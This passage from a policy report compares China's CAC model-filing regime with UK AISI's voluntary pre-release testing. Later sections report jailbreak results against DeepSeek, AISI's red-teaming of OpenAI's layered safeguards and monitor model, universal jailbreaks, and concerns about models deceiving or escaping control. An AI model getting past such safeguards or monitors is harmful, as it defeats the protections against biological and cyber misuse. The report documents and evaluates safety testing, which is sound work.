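These pass marks are averages, so a model can pass even if it fails every question on one risk. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 about inciting subversion, so a model that gave a forbidden answer to all of them would lose about 2.5 percentage points and could still score well above 90%. For the refusal test, a bank of 500 questions needs only 20 on a given risk, so a model that answered all 20 and refused everything else would refuse about 96%, just enough to pass. The start-up also writes the questions itself, so it can make them easier.

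The documents also give providers some leeway. TC260 made the pass marks mandatory but only recommended the sizes of the question banks and the keyword list. A provider could report that it did not meet a requirement, explain why and describe how it planned to fix the problem. The report would then conclude that it met the requirements "partially". The 2025 standard keeps the 90% mark for answers and the 5% limit on data sources in the main text, but moves most of the other numbers to an appendix labelled "for reference". The letters GB/T in the standard's number mean that it is recommended, not compulsory. Even so, Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for model filing.

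The newer standard is stricter in a few places. The question banks must cover every language and medium that the service supports, and developers must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The standard is less strict about users who enter forbidden content. Under TC260-003, providers were to take measures such as suspending anyone who did so three times in a row or five times in a day, but they can now set the number themselves.

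Under the 2024 rules, the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for its legality must all sign an in-house assessment. One person may sign in two of these roles. The authorities therefore have named people to contact if the report turns out to be false.

### From the provincial office to the published list

The start-up now sends its file to the provincial cyberspace office. According to the Guangzhou guide, the file contains the filing form, the assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the labelling rules for training data, the blocked keywords and the test questions. The start-up also provides details of its programming interface and two kinds of test account, one with the company's content moderation switched on and one with no added moderation.

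The account without moderation is the most valuable part of the filing. A chatbot often looks well behaved because a separate filter catches bad answers before the user sees them. By comparing the accounts with and without moderation, officials can tell whether the good behavior comes from the model or the filter.

The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it finds problems, the start-up has to correct its paperwork or adjust the model and submit again. According to the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed, this can take several rounds of retraining. Some said the CAC had outsourced tests to other organisations, while others said some provincial offices only forward the documents to Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces or may have changed since 2024.

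If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the file to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical evaluation. A company that fails at this stage must restart the model filing. If it passes, it receives a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to a public list on its website. The CAC updates this list from time to time and includes only basic details. Once the chatbot is live, the start-up must prominently display the model's name and filing number.

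The Guangzhou guide sets no deadline for either office. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, estimates that the model filing takes three to six months, the algorithm filing two to five months or more, and registration two to three months. By these unofficial estimates, the start-up would wait five to eleven months or more if it completed the algorithm filing before starting the model filing.

Established companies have to wait too. Apple received approval in July 2026 to offer Apple Intelligence on iPhones in China, and on 9 November Shanghai's regulator announced that Apple had also registered it for tablets and laptops. The news site bdnews24.com reported this in *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026), adding that Chinese users were due to get the features in December.

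New versions get much less attention. A company must report changes to its filed information within ten working days, and the 2025 standard requires it to repeat its in-house assessment after an important update. But Qian explains in *China's AI Landscape* that the public registry generally records families of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single "DeepSeek" entry, although R1 was the company's first major model trained to reason at length before answering. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the registry whether officials tested a particular version before its release.

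### Approval without a licence

Scholars have disagreed about whether developers in effect need permission to release a model. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that, according to lawyers, many AI firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan concluded that regulators had turned registration into something close to licensing by not accepting registrations until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

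Sheehan is right about the model filing. It is prior approval, because the company gets its number only after two offices have passed the model, and Pi and colleagues write that operating without a number is illegal. Zhang's description fits the lighter registration better, and may also reflect how unsettled the procedure was in its first months.

At least under the 2022 rules, a company may complete the algorithm filing after launch, so the filing is not prior approval. Registration falls between this kind of filing and prior approval. Pi and colleagues describe it as a streamlined process, mainly for record-keeping, without substantive approval beforehand. But under the Guangzhou guide, officials issue a registered product's number only after a review, so a local office can at least delay a launch.

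The model filing has a weak legal basis for the power it gives officials. Article 17 does not mention provincial tests, accounts without moderation or a second review in Beijing, and Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and testing. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which rank below laws and State Council regulations, and the Administrative Licensing Law does not let departments create new licences through such rules. This may be one reason the CAC calls the procedure a filing. Article 23 of the Measures separately requires providers to obtain a licence where another law requires one.

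An American company in this position might sue, but a Chinese developer has less to gain from doing so because it will need the same regulator's cooperation for its next product. It may also have no decision to challenge. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail the process, since one that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again. For a start-up running out of money, endless corrections have much the same effect as a refusal.

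The informality also lets the CAC change its demands quickly. The lawyers complained that one company's experience could differ from another's three months later. This is hard on developers, but it means officials could probably add a new kind of test without waiting for a new law.

### Dangers outside the tests

Chinese regulators have not publicly added tests for the dangers that worried US officials. The TC260 document of 2024 told providers to "pay close attention" to long-term risks, to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test questions, pass marks or reporting duties for these risks. The main text of the 2025 standard omits this passage.

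Some of the 31 risks could overlap with these dangers. A provider might treat a request for a nerve-agent recipe as a threat to national security and put it in the bank of questions to refuse. But a refusal test measures whether a model declines to answer, which reveals little about what it could do. To learn whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, testers have to remove or get around its safeguards, ask it to solve hard laboratory problems and have biologists judge the answers, but neither standard includes such testing.

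The CAC or its contractors could attempt some of this work with an account that bypasses the provider's moderation. There is no official description of what they test. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content comes first, so testers probably scrutinize a model's political answers far more than its knowledge of virology.

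## What has China's filing system stopped or changed?

China's filing system has delayed products, kept some out of app stores and helped shape how Chinese chatbots answer political questions. There is no public case of officials using it to stop a model that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. However, the record is one-sided because the CAC names the services that complete the filing but not those that fail or are withdrawn.

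### From eight approvals to 1,245 filings

The first approved chatbots opened to the Chinese public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Interim Measures came into force. Yicai Global's *Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance among first eight to open public access to LLMs* counted eight models, while Global Times' *China approves first batch of AI language models* (2023) counted 11. Investors valued the approvals, with SenseTime's shares rising by as much as 7.3% that day and Baidu's by 4.8%, according to The Star's *Baidu, SenseTime among first firms to win China AI approval* (2023).

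The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) now announces new totals every two months. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the early figures for model filings, and the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives the latest.

| End of | Completed model filings | Registered products |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not available |
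| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These are running totals of everything ever filed. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new filings in 2025. Added to the 302 at the end of 2024, they make exactly 748. The two-monthly figures for 2026 add up the same way, so the CAC apparently doesn't subtract services that have closed. ABC Color also warns that the totals don't equal the number of models developed or companies in the industry.

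The CAC completed about 20 filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. In September and October 2026 it completed 133, more than two a day. Pi and colleagues are unsure whether officials can fully verify the detailed files companies submit. Unless the authorities have hired testers as fast as filings have grown, they are probably relying more on the companies' own assessments.

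Registrations grew even faster. Local offices completed 49 in March and April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, and 224 in September and October. In between, the CAC ran a national campaign against companies that had failed to file or register, which probably led some of them to comply. But demand was also rising, from 602 million users at the end of 2025 to more than 700 million in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million*.

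### Delays without published refusals

The CAC's notices do not include the number of companies that applied, had to resubmit or withdrew, so nobody outside the government can calculate an approval rate. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 described repeated rounds of correction, which would result in few formal refusals for the CAC to publish.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the filing system delayed public releases. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, more than five months later. Regulators can't account for the whole wait, since the rules had been in force for barely two weeks and Baidu was still improving the product. On the day of the first approvals, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek had applied but were still waiting. By then, Chinese developers had launched almost 80 models with more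 than a billion parameters, about ten times the number approved, though many were probably never meant for the public.

Apple had the longest documented wait. It began submitting parts of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in early 2025. The authorities suspended their review that June and approved the iPhone version in July 2026, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*. Apple also changed the product. It had planned to rely on other companies' models in China, but trained its own language model for the country with Alibaba's support, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator*.

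That is a large concession from one of the world's richest companies, and it shows that officials can hold up a release for a year and a half. But in June 2025 the *Financial Times* linked the delay to the trade war between Beijing and Washington, and no public evidence suggests that the features failed a test. A government that can stop a release for trade reasons has real power over the developer, but the delay doesn't show that officials have learned anything about the model, including whether it is safe.

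Most foreign models, including those of OpenAI and Google, remain officially unavailable in China. The filing requirement is only one reason. China's internet filters also block many foreign services, and OpenAI does not offer its products there. The exclusion is also incomplete. Jiang's *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public* reported that when the first Chinese chatbots opened in 2023, some users said they were content to keep using ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

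### What happens to companies that don't file

A company that skips the filing may be unable to launch, or may have to take its service down. Pi and colleagues also list fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. App stores now do much of the routine enforcement, so the regulator does not have to find every unfiled app itself. Some stores demand an algorithm filing number before they list a new app. Huawei added a special check of generative AI filings to its store during the 2026 campaign, according to etnet's *內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*.

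The CAC launched national campaigns on AI in 2025 and 2026. In the first phase of the 2025 campaign, which targeted unfiled models among other things, officials dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. In Shanghai, platforms took down about 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, officials dealt with 14,000 websites, apps and agents nationwide, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026).

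These totals don't show how much the filing system itself has stopped. The 2026 campaign also covered weak content moderation, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material, and the CAC did not say how many of the 14,000 products had failed to file. An agent can be a chatbot character that someone set up in a few minutes on another company's platform. Removing thousands of them is routine upkeep, and is weak evidence of the regulator's power over the companies that build the underlying models.

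In 2024, the cyberspace office in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, ordered a small business to stop offering ChatGPT to the public, which it had been doing without an assessment or filing. In a case described on Mondaq, an unnamed company connected its product to a filed model and assumed it had nothing more to do, but local inspectors made it complete the procedure.

Large companies have also faced mild penalties. In April 2026, officials found that three ByteDance products, including the video editor Jianying, had not properly labelled AI-generated content. Acting partly under the Interim Measures, they summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered corrections and required action against the staff responsible, according to etnet, which mentioned no fine or suspension. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of 2025, found that penalties across the country mostly concerned content or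 missing filings. It cites Zhumengdao, a role-playing app whose operator Shanghai officials summoned in June 2025 over its characters' vulgar replies.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

The clearest sign that Chinese rules affect the models themselves comes from asking Chinese and foreign models the same questions. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Baichuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek, and to models from OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama families. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%.

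When the Chinese models did answer, their replies were shorter and more often wrong. DeepSeek's answers contained inaccuracies in 22% of cases, whereas no foreign model exceeded 10%. An evasive or false answer may mislead users more than a refusal, because users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the 2023 rules. Chinese internet companies censored their products long before then, and models trained on Chinese websites learn from text that censors have already filtered. To measure what the filing added, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model from before and after its developer prepared for the official tests. Still, developers must test their models on these same subjects to complete the filing, so the requirement very likely had some effect.

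Some of the censorship happens outside the model. In January 2025, *Wired* tested DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 in the company's app and on other computers. In the app, R1 sometimes began to answer a sensitive question before a filter erased the reply. Copies running elsewhere had no such filter but still tended to follow the government's line, because DeepSeek had trained the model to do so.

Chinese content rules can therefore affect users in countries where the rules have no legal force. If a developer trains one model for both the Chinese public and open release, everyone who downloads it gets the same trained behaviour. But anyone with the weights can undo that training. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China.

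### DeepSeek and the limits of the filing

Changing what a chatbot says about Chinese history is a form of leverage, but it doesn't show that the CAC has leverage over the more dangerous abilities of frontier models. DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, is the best test of that. It built models that competed with the leading American ones, and the filing rules clearly applied to it because it offered those models to the Chinese public.

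DeepSeek followed the procedure. Its first algorithm filing appeared in the batch that the CAC disclosed in June 2024. Seven months later, in January 2025, it released R1, the model that made it famous, both as a public service and as an open-weight model. There is no public sign that a regulator delayed the release or asked for changes, though the registry would not show whether R1 was tested separately.

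Because the filing rules exempt non-public work, DeepSeek could train R1 without filing, and it would not have had to file if it had kept the finished model for its own engineers. This exemption matters more as developers use their best models internally, for example to write code for the next generation of models. A model used only inside a company can still cause harm if it helps a spy steal secrets or escapes the staff's control.

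Because DeepSeek had published R1's weights, suspending its app would not have recalled the copies people had downloaded, and the app's safety filters do not come with the weights. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers rated the safety of R1 on its own as moderate, roughly comparable to an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They reported better results when they added the company's separate risk-control system, which anyone running the downloaded model can leave out.

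A September 2025 test by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggests how much this can matter. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI had a national interest in a result that made Chinese models look bad, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

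Chinese officials have some power over openly published files. The 2026 campaign removed nine open-source datasets that broke the rules. Officials could presumably also order Chinese websites to remove model weights, although there is no known case of this.

The filing requirement also doesn't apply to services that a Chinese company offers only abroad. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, runs one companion app in China, Xingye, and a separate one abroad, Talkie. Under the text of the Measures, only Xingye needs a filing. A company could use the same approach for a more dangerous product and leave its safety to foreign regulators.

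The most serious gap concerns the abilities that worried the US government in 2023. The filing standards don't require DeepSeek to test whether its models give out dangerous information about biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in his company's tests for this, producing the information with almost no resistance. He added that he did not think the model was dangerous yet. Amodei runs a competing company and favours restrictions on chip sales to China, so his word alone proves little, but the CAC has published no test results that would confirm or contradict him.

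This leaves the CAC with indirect leverage. DeepSeek needs the regulator's goodwill to run its service in China and must cooperate with inspections, so it would probably answer an official who asked about a biological or cyber risk, though we don't know whether any official has asked.

### Could the CAC turn the filing to new risks?

Defenders of the Chinese approach can reply that the difficult part is already in place, and that officials would only need to add questions about a new danger to cover it.

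Regulators have already extended the filing procedure to new products several times. In July and August 2026, seven of the new filings were for AI services that run on the phone itself, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reported that phone services from Honor, Xiaomi and the start-up StepFun followed in September. The CAC's November notice also includes a service designed for human-like interaction.

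Special rules for human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's survey, places them at the end of a series of AI rules that began with recommendation algorithms in 2022. The December 2025 draft aimed to stop companion chatbots from manipulating users or making them dependent. It proposed requiring a person to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide, a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a security assessment once a service reached a million registered users.

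Those rules took effect less than seven months after their first draft. Zou and Zhang (2025) note in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that Chinese lawmakers often use "interim" rules to try out an approach before writing a higher-level law. If the Chinese leadership decided that frontier models were dangerous, a lack of legal tools would probably not delay it for long.

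The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and could escape human control. It also discusses how flaws in open-source models can spread to the products built on them. But the framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no rule and does not lose its filing number.

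The amended Cybersecurity Law carries more legal weight but is less detailed. Legislators adopted the amendment on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, computing power and training data, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not require developers to test for any particular ability or wait for permission before training. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious network-security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers to the Cybersecurity Law, which now carries these heavier penalties.

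Incident reporting has also become more specific. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 published a guide that sorts generative AI incidents into four levels. According to Mondaq's review, providers should report at once if an incident in one of the top three levels occurs five times in 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or may harm society. The examples it gives are serious violations of the Core Socialist Values and large data leaks. A frontier model's attempt to copy itself to another server might fit one of the levels, but the drafters were evidently thinking mainly of other kinds of incidents.

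In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a proposal to require an expert ethics review for certain kinds of AI research, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems and systems that influence public opinion. A developer would first need to pass an initial review, then apply for a second one by outside experts. Unlike the model filing, these reviews could take place before a product exists. The effect on frontier models would depend on whether reviewers treated general-purpose models as highly autonomous, which is far from obvious.

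There is also a small sign that enforcement is changing. In its account of the 2026 campaign, the CAC praised MiniMax for blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software, etnet reported. Until then, most published enforcement had concerned content and paperwork. The praise shows that officials consider preventing cyber misuse part of a provider's job.

The reply is right that officials could adapt the filing quickly, but the change would be harder than it implies. Adding a bank of questions a model should refuse is easy, but a serious test of biological or hacking ability needs specialists, secure facilities and a decision about how much ability is too much. A new test at public launch would also miss models that stay inside a company, unless the CAC reversed the exemption for non-public work.

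### A strong gate or a negotiated one?

Researchers who study the procedure tend to emphasise the state's control. Pi and colleagues classify it as "pre-market approval", unlike Britain's register of public-sector algorithms, which cannot be used to stop anything. They point out that filing gives officials an overview of the whole industry as well as leverage over individual companies. Few governments know as much about who offers AI to their public. By November 2025, the algorithm register contained 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, 76% of which had only one entry.

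Zou and Zhang describe China's rule-making as a "negotiable policy space" in which companies, academics and ministries influence the rules. They attribute the softer text of July 2023 to comments on the April draft, and observe that policy statements consistently put "development" before "security". Liming Wang, a prominent legal scholar they cite, argued that the greatest danger for China was falling behind technologically.

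Local governments have their own reasons to want filings to succeed. Shenzhen offers companies subsidies of up to 1 million yuan, about $140,000, for each algorithm they register. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) presents the city's more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total, as an industrial achievement. Qian's study of more than 6,000 registry records found that private companies drive development while local governments compete to attract them. An office in such a city is therefore unlikely to be eager to reject a promising local company's filing.

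The two accounts are compatible because they concern different decisions. A small company with an unfiled chatbot and a foreign company that wants Chinese customers can't easily avoid the filing requirement. A leading Chinese developer deals with officials who want it to succeed and who mainly need its product to stay within political limits. It is uncertain whether the filing system would stop a national champion's new model that met every content rule but turned out to be dangerous, a situation that has not publicly arisen. The CAC would have to choose between protecting the country's lead in an important technology and guarding against a risk that its filing standards don't measure.

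## What did companies promise at Bletchley, and how does UK testing work?

At Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, leading AI companies agreed in general terms to work with governments on testing their next models. They did not promise to share any particular model or to delay a release until testing was finished. British testers have since found serious faults in OpenAI products before launch. OpenAI fixed most of them quickly, but the company alone decided when to release the products.

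### The testing statement and the Declaration

The agreement is *Safety Testing* (2023), a short statement that the UK government issued as chair of the summit. It names the leaders of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom) and the European Union. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

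These participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They acknowledged that someone should assess new models "before and after they are deployed", and that developers and governments share responsibility for this. The governments planned to build up their own testing teams, develop common methods and, when safe, share results with other countries where a model would be used.

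The statement does not specify which models the companies will submit, how long before release they will do so, or what kind of access testers will get. It sets no penalty for a company that refuses, and it does not require developers to fix faults or even reply to the testers.

The text also gives Britain a weaker position than its role as host suggests. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure outsiders test models "developed within their countries", and most of the companies on the list develop their models in the United States. Other governments remain responsible for protecting their citizens from models used in their countries, but the text gives them no right to examine a model before it is used there.

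In its press release that day, the UK government (2023) called the agreement a "ground-breaking plan", a generous description given that the text had no timetable. A more specific promise had come in June 2023, when Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his AI taskforce "priority access" to their systems. When the taskforce became AISI, the government wrote only that it "will seek" the same access for the institute.

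The testing statement is separate from the Bletchley Declaration, though people often confuse the two. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that countries, but no companies, had agreed to the Declaration the day before. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* describes the opportunities and risks of AI, calls for cooperation, and affirms that developers of unusually powerful AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. China signed the Declaration but does not appear in the testing statement.

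### Why ministers did not legislate

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that understanding should come before law. He also called the decision not to rush "a point of principle", because his government would always presume in favour of innovation.

UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible department had just one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. With so little expertise, the department could have received test reports from developers but would have struggled to judge their quality.

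Voluntary testing was also faster to set up than legislation. Britain's Online Safety Act became law on the day of Sunak's speech, four and a half years after the first white paper. AISI had begun testing unreleased models by early February 2024, three months after the summit.

Investment was another concern. Sunak boasted in his speech that all the leading AI companies had chosen Britain for their European headquarters, and Hogarth's report warned that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation". The Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, linked the light approach to ministers' enthusiasm for AI's economic opportunities. Britain also wanted access to unreleased models, which American companies could easily withhold because the models were not yet on sale in Britain.

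Critics responded to Sunak's speech at once. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), called the claim that nobody understands AI "overly bleak". He said it ignored years of research into how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. Another academic, in comments collected by the University of Oxford (2023), suggested that regulation might be necessary if companies would not share their data. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported that firms across the sector were also asking for clarity and oversight.

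Sunak's argument is strong against a law that sets detailed safety standards, since nobody in 2023 knew which test score should keep a model off the market. It is much weaker against a law that only requires developers to give government testers access to their models. Parliament could pass such a law without knowing what makes a model safe, and the access would help officials find out. Biden's order had already shown that a government could demand information without setting a standard.

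The better objection to a duty of access is that, in practice, a company could comply by only handing over a login a few days before launch. The most useful tests need its engineers to explain how the safeguards work and build special versions for the testers. Ministers could reasonably hope to get more of that help by asking for it. But companies can refuse a request, and the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to do so.

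### A tester that does not issue certificates

AISI's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator". Its tests are not meant to designate any system as "safe", and the institute "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The government wanted companies to act when testers found a risk, but said it was still developing the process for this with them.

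These limits reflect the state of the science. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but if testers find no dangerous ability, that may only mean they did not try hard enough. UK AISI insisted in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its results are not "government safety certificates". The limits also protect the government from blame if a model it has examined later causes harm, and stop companies from advertising a model as officially approved.

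Unlike the Chinese model filing, AISI's tests have no pass mark, so there is nothing for a developer to fail.

Beyond the initial £100 million, the government promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute still needed it. UK AISI now says it has a budget of £66 million per financial year, priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities, and over £15 million for outside research grants.

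AISI started with very few staff but grew quickly. It had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by May, when it announced an office in San Francisco, close to most of the companies it tests. The team has probably grown a good deal in the more than two years since. Recruiting from places such as Google DeepMind and Oxford helped the institute find faults that the companies' own staff had missed.

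### How a test runs

AISI cannot test every model, so it first chooses which to test by estimating how likely each is to have harmful abilities, based on training compute and how widely the developer plans to make the model available, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It has no fixed compute threshold like the one in Biden's order. It considers both open-weight and closed models, and its remit includes narrow systems, such as a tool for biology, if they could do great harm.

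AISI needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release, but anyone can test one afterwards. In April 2024 the institute tested several public models and found that even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards.

The institute's plan of February 2024 set out four areas for testing before release:

- misuse, mainly help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks
- effects on individuals and society
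- autonomous behaviour, such as a model copying itself, deceiving people or building more capable models
- safeguards, meaning how well the developer's protections withstand attack

Testers usually start with large sets of questions that a computer can mark, which are quick and give a rough idea of what a model knows. In one early exercise, AISI asked models released between 2021 and 2023 a set of 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. A good score does not show that someone could carry out an attack, so AISI mainly uses the results to decide what to investigate further.

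Experts then red-team the model. AISI also runs studies comparing how people do on a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as web search, because a model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds little danger. To evaluate agents (systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision), testers set a complete task and watch how far the system gets. In a demonstration for the Bletchley summit, an agent was given the task of stealing a volunteer's login details. It researched him and drafted a convincing email, but could not set up an account to send it from.

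The time available for testing depends on the company. Across the industry, some outside testers have had no access before release, while others have had more than 20 working days. A few days is enough for a team to run question sets it has already prepared, but not to design new tests around the model's particular safeguards or check whether a fix has worked.

AISI gives its findings to the developer but does not guarantee that they are accurate or complete. It also uses them to advise ministers and may share them with allied governments. The public sees only a selection because the institute withholds commercial secrets, anything that might help an attacker, and its methods, which it keeps confidential so that developers cannot prepare for the tests. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good the tests are.

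### The work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

The best-documented case is AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for the user, and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model that year. OpenAI released the agent on 17 July and GPT-5 in August. The company had no firm evidence that either could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it applied the safeguards it reserves for models that might.

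Those safeguards come in layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A program picks out conversations about biology, and a second model, the monitor, can block the answer. Staff and software also look for suspicious accounts and ban them. An attacker needs to get past all of these, ideally with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many requests.

AISI began attacking this system in May. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the company provided, which was far more than any customer gets.

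| What AISI received | What it made possible |
|---|---|
| The product as users would see it | Testing all the safeguards together |
| Versions of the model with certain guardrails removed | Seeing what the model can do, apart from what it refuses to do |
| Unreleased prototypes of the safeguards | Finding faults while engineers could still change the design |
| OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse | Comparing what the safeguards blocked with what they should block |
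| The monitor's written reasoning | Working out why it missed something |
| Some safeguards and account bans switched off | Testing one layer at a time without losing the account |

A Chinese developer must also give officials access to an account without added moderation, but the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse. Removing the model's own guardrails allows a deeper test.

The two teams met about once a week. AISI reported a weakness, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the product, describes four such rounds, some of which tested an older model, o3, with earlier safeguards. AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them all.

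By the time GPT-5 came out, AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product's software, retrained the programs that detect dangerous content and corrected how it enforced its rules on users. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the whole system substantially stronger as a result. By the end of testing, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before the attack succeeded.

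But OpenAI released GPT-5 before the repairs were complete. In the model's system card, it disclosed that one of AISI's jailbreaks got past every layer and "is being patched". It argued that a real attacker would have triggered numerous warnings while developing the technique and lost the account. That is plausible, since AISI had worked with the bans switched off and with inside knowledge that criminals lack. The decision was still OpenAI's, and British officials had no power to make it wait for the patch.

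The extra access seems to have mattered. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5 through its programming interface. It found several partial weaknesses but, unlike AISI, no technique that got high-quality answers past all the safeguards. The teams also differed in skill and method, so the comparison only suggests that a company could make its model look safer by giving testers less time and information.

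Most of what is public about these tests comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that cooperation works. Its admission that one fault remained unpatched makes the account more credible. The number of faults is also hard to dismiss, because a government team found them after OpenAI had already employed hundreds of outside testers.

Even testing this thorough comes late for some risks. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, also examined GPT-5 before release. It noted in the same system card that if it had found serious risks from OpenAI's internal use of the model or from theft of the weights, the best time to act would already have passed. Testers can address those risks only if they get access during training or earlier, and the Bletchley statement does not mention training.

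### The Seoul commitments

The Bletchley statement did not say what a developer should do if tests showed that a model was too dangerous. Britain and South Korea tried to fill this gap with voluntary commitments, which they announced at a second summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has 16 original signatories. They include most of the Bletchley companies as well as IBM, Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

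Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon until its safeguards reliably prevented this. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

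On paper, that goes further than anything in Biden's order, which never required a developer to stop. It also covers development, so it could apply to a model that a company kept for its own use. But each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and may revise its approach if it publicly explains the change. Two companies could have equally dangerous models, and one could release its model while the other withheld its own, without either breaking its commitment.

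Britain also gained less from Seoul than a co-organiser might expect. The commitments mention outside evaluation "as appropriate" by independent testers, by the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, or by bodies that government chooses. None of the 16 original signatories has its headquarters in Britain, so the text does not entitle AISI to test any of their models.

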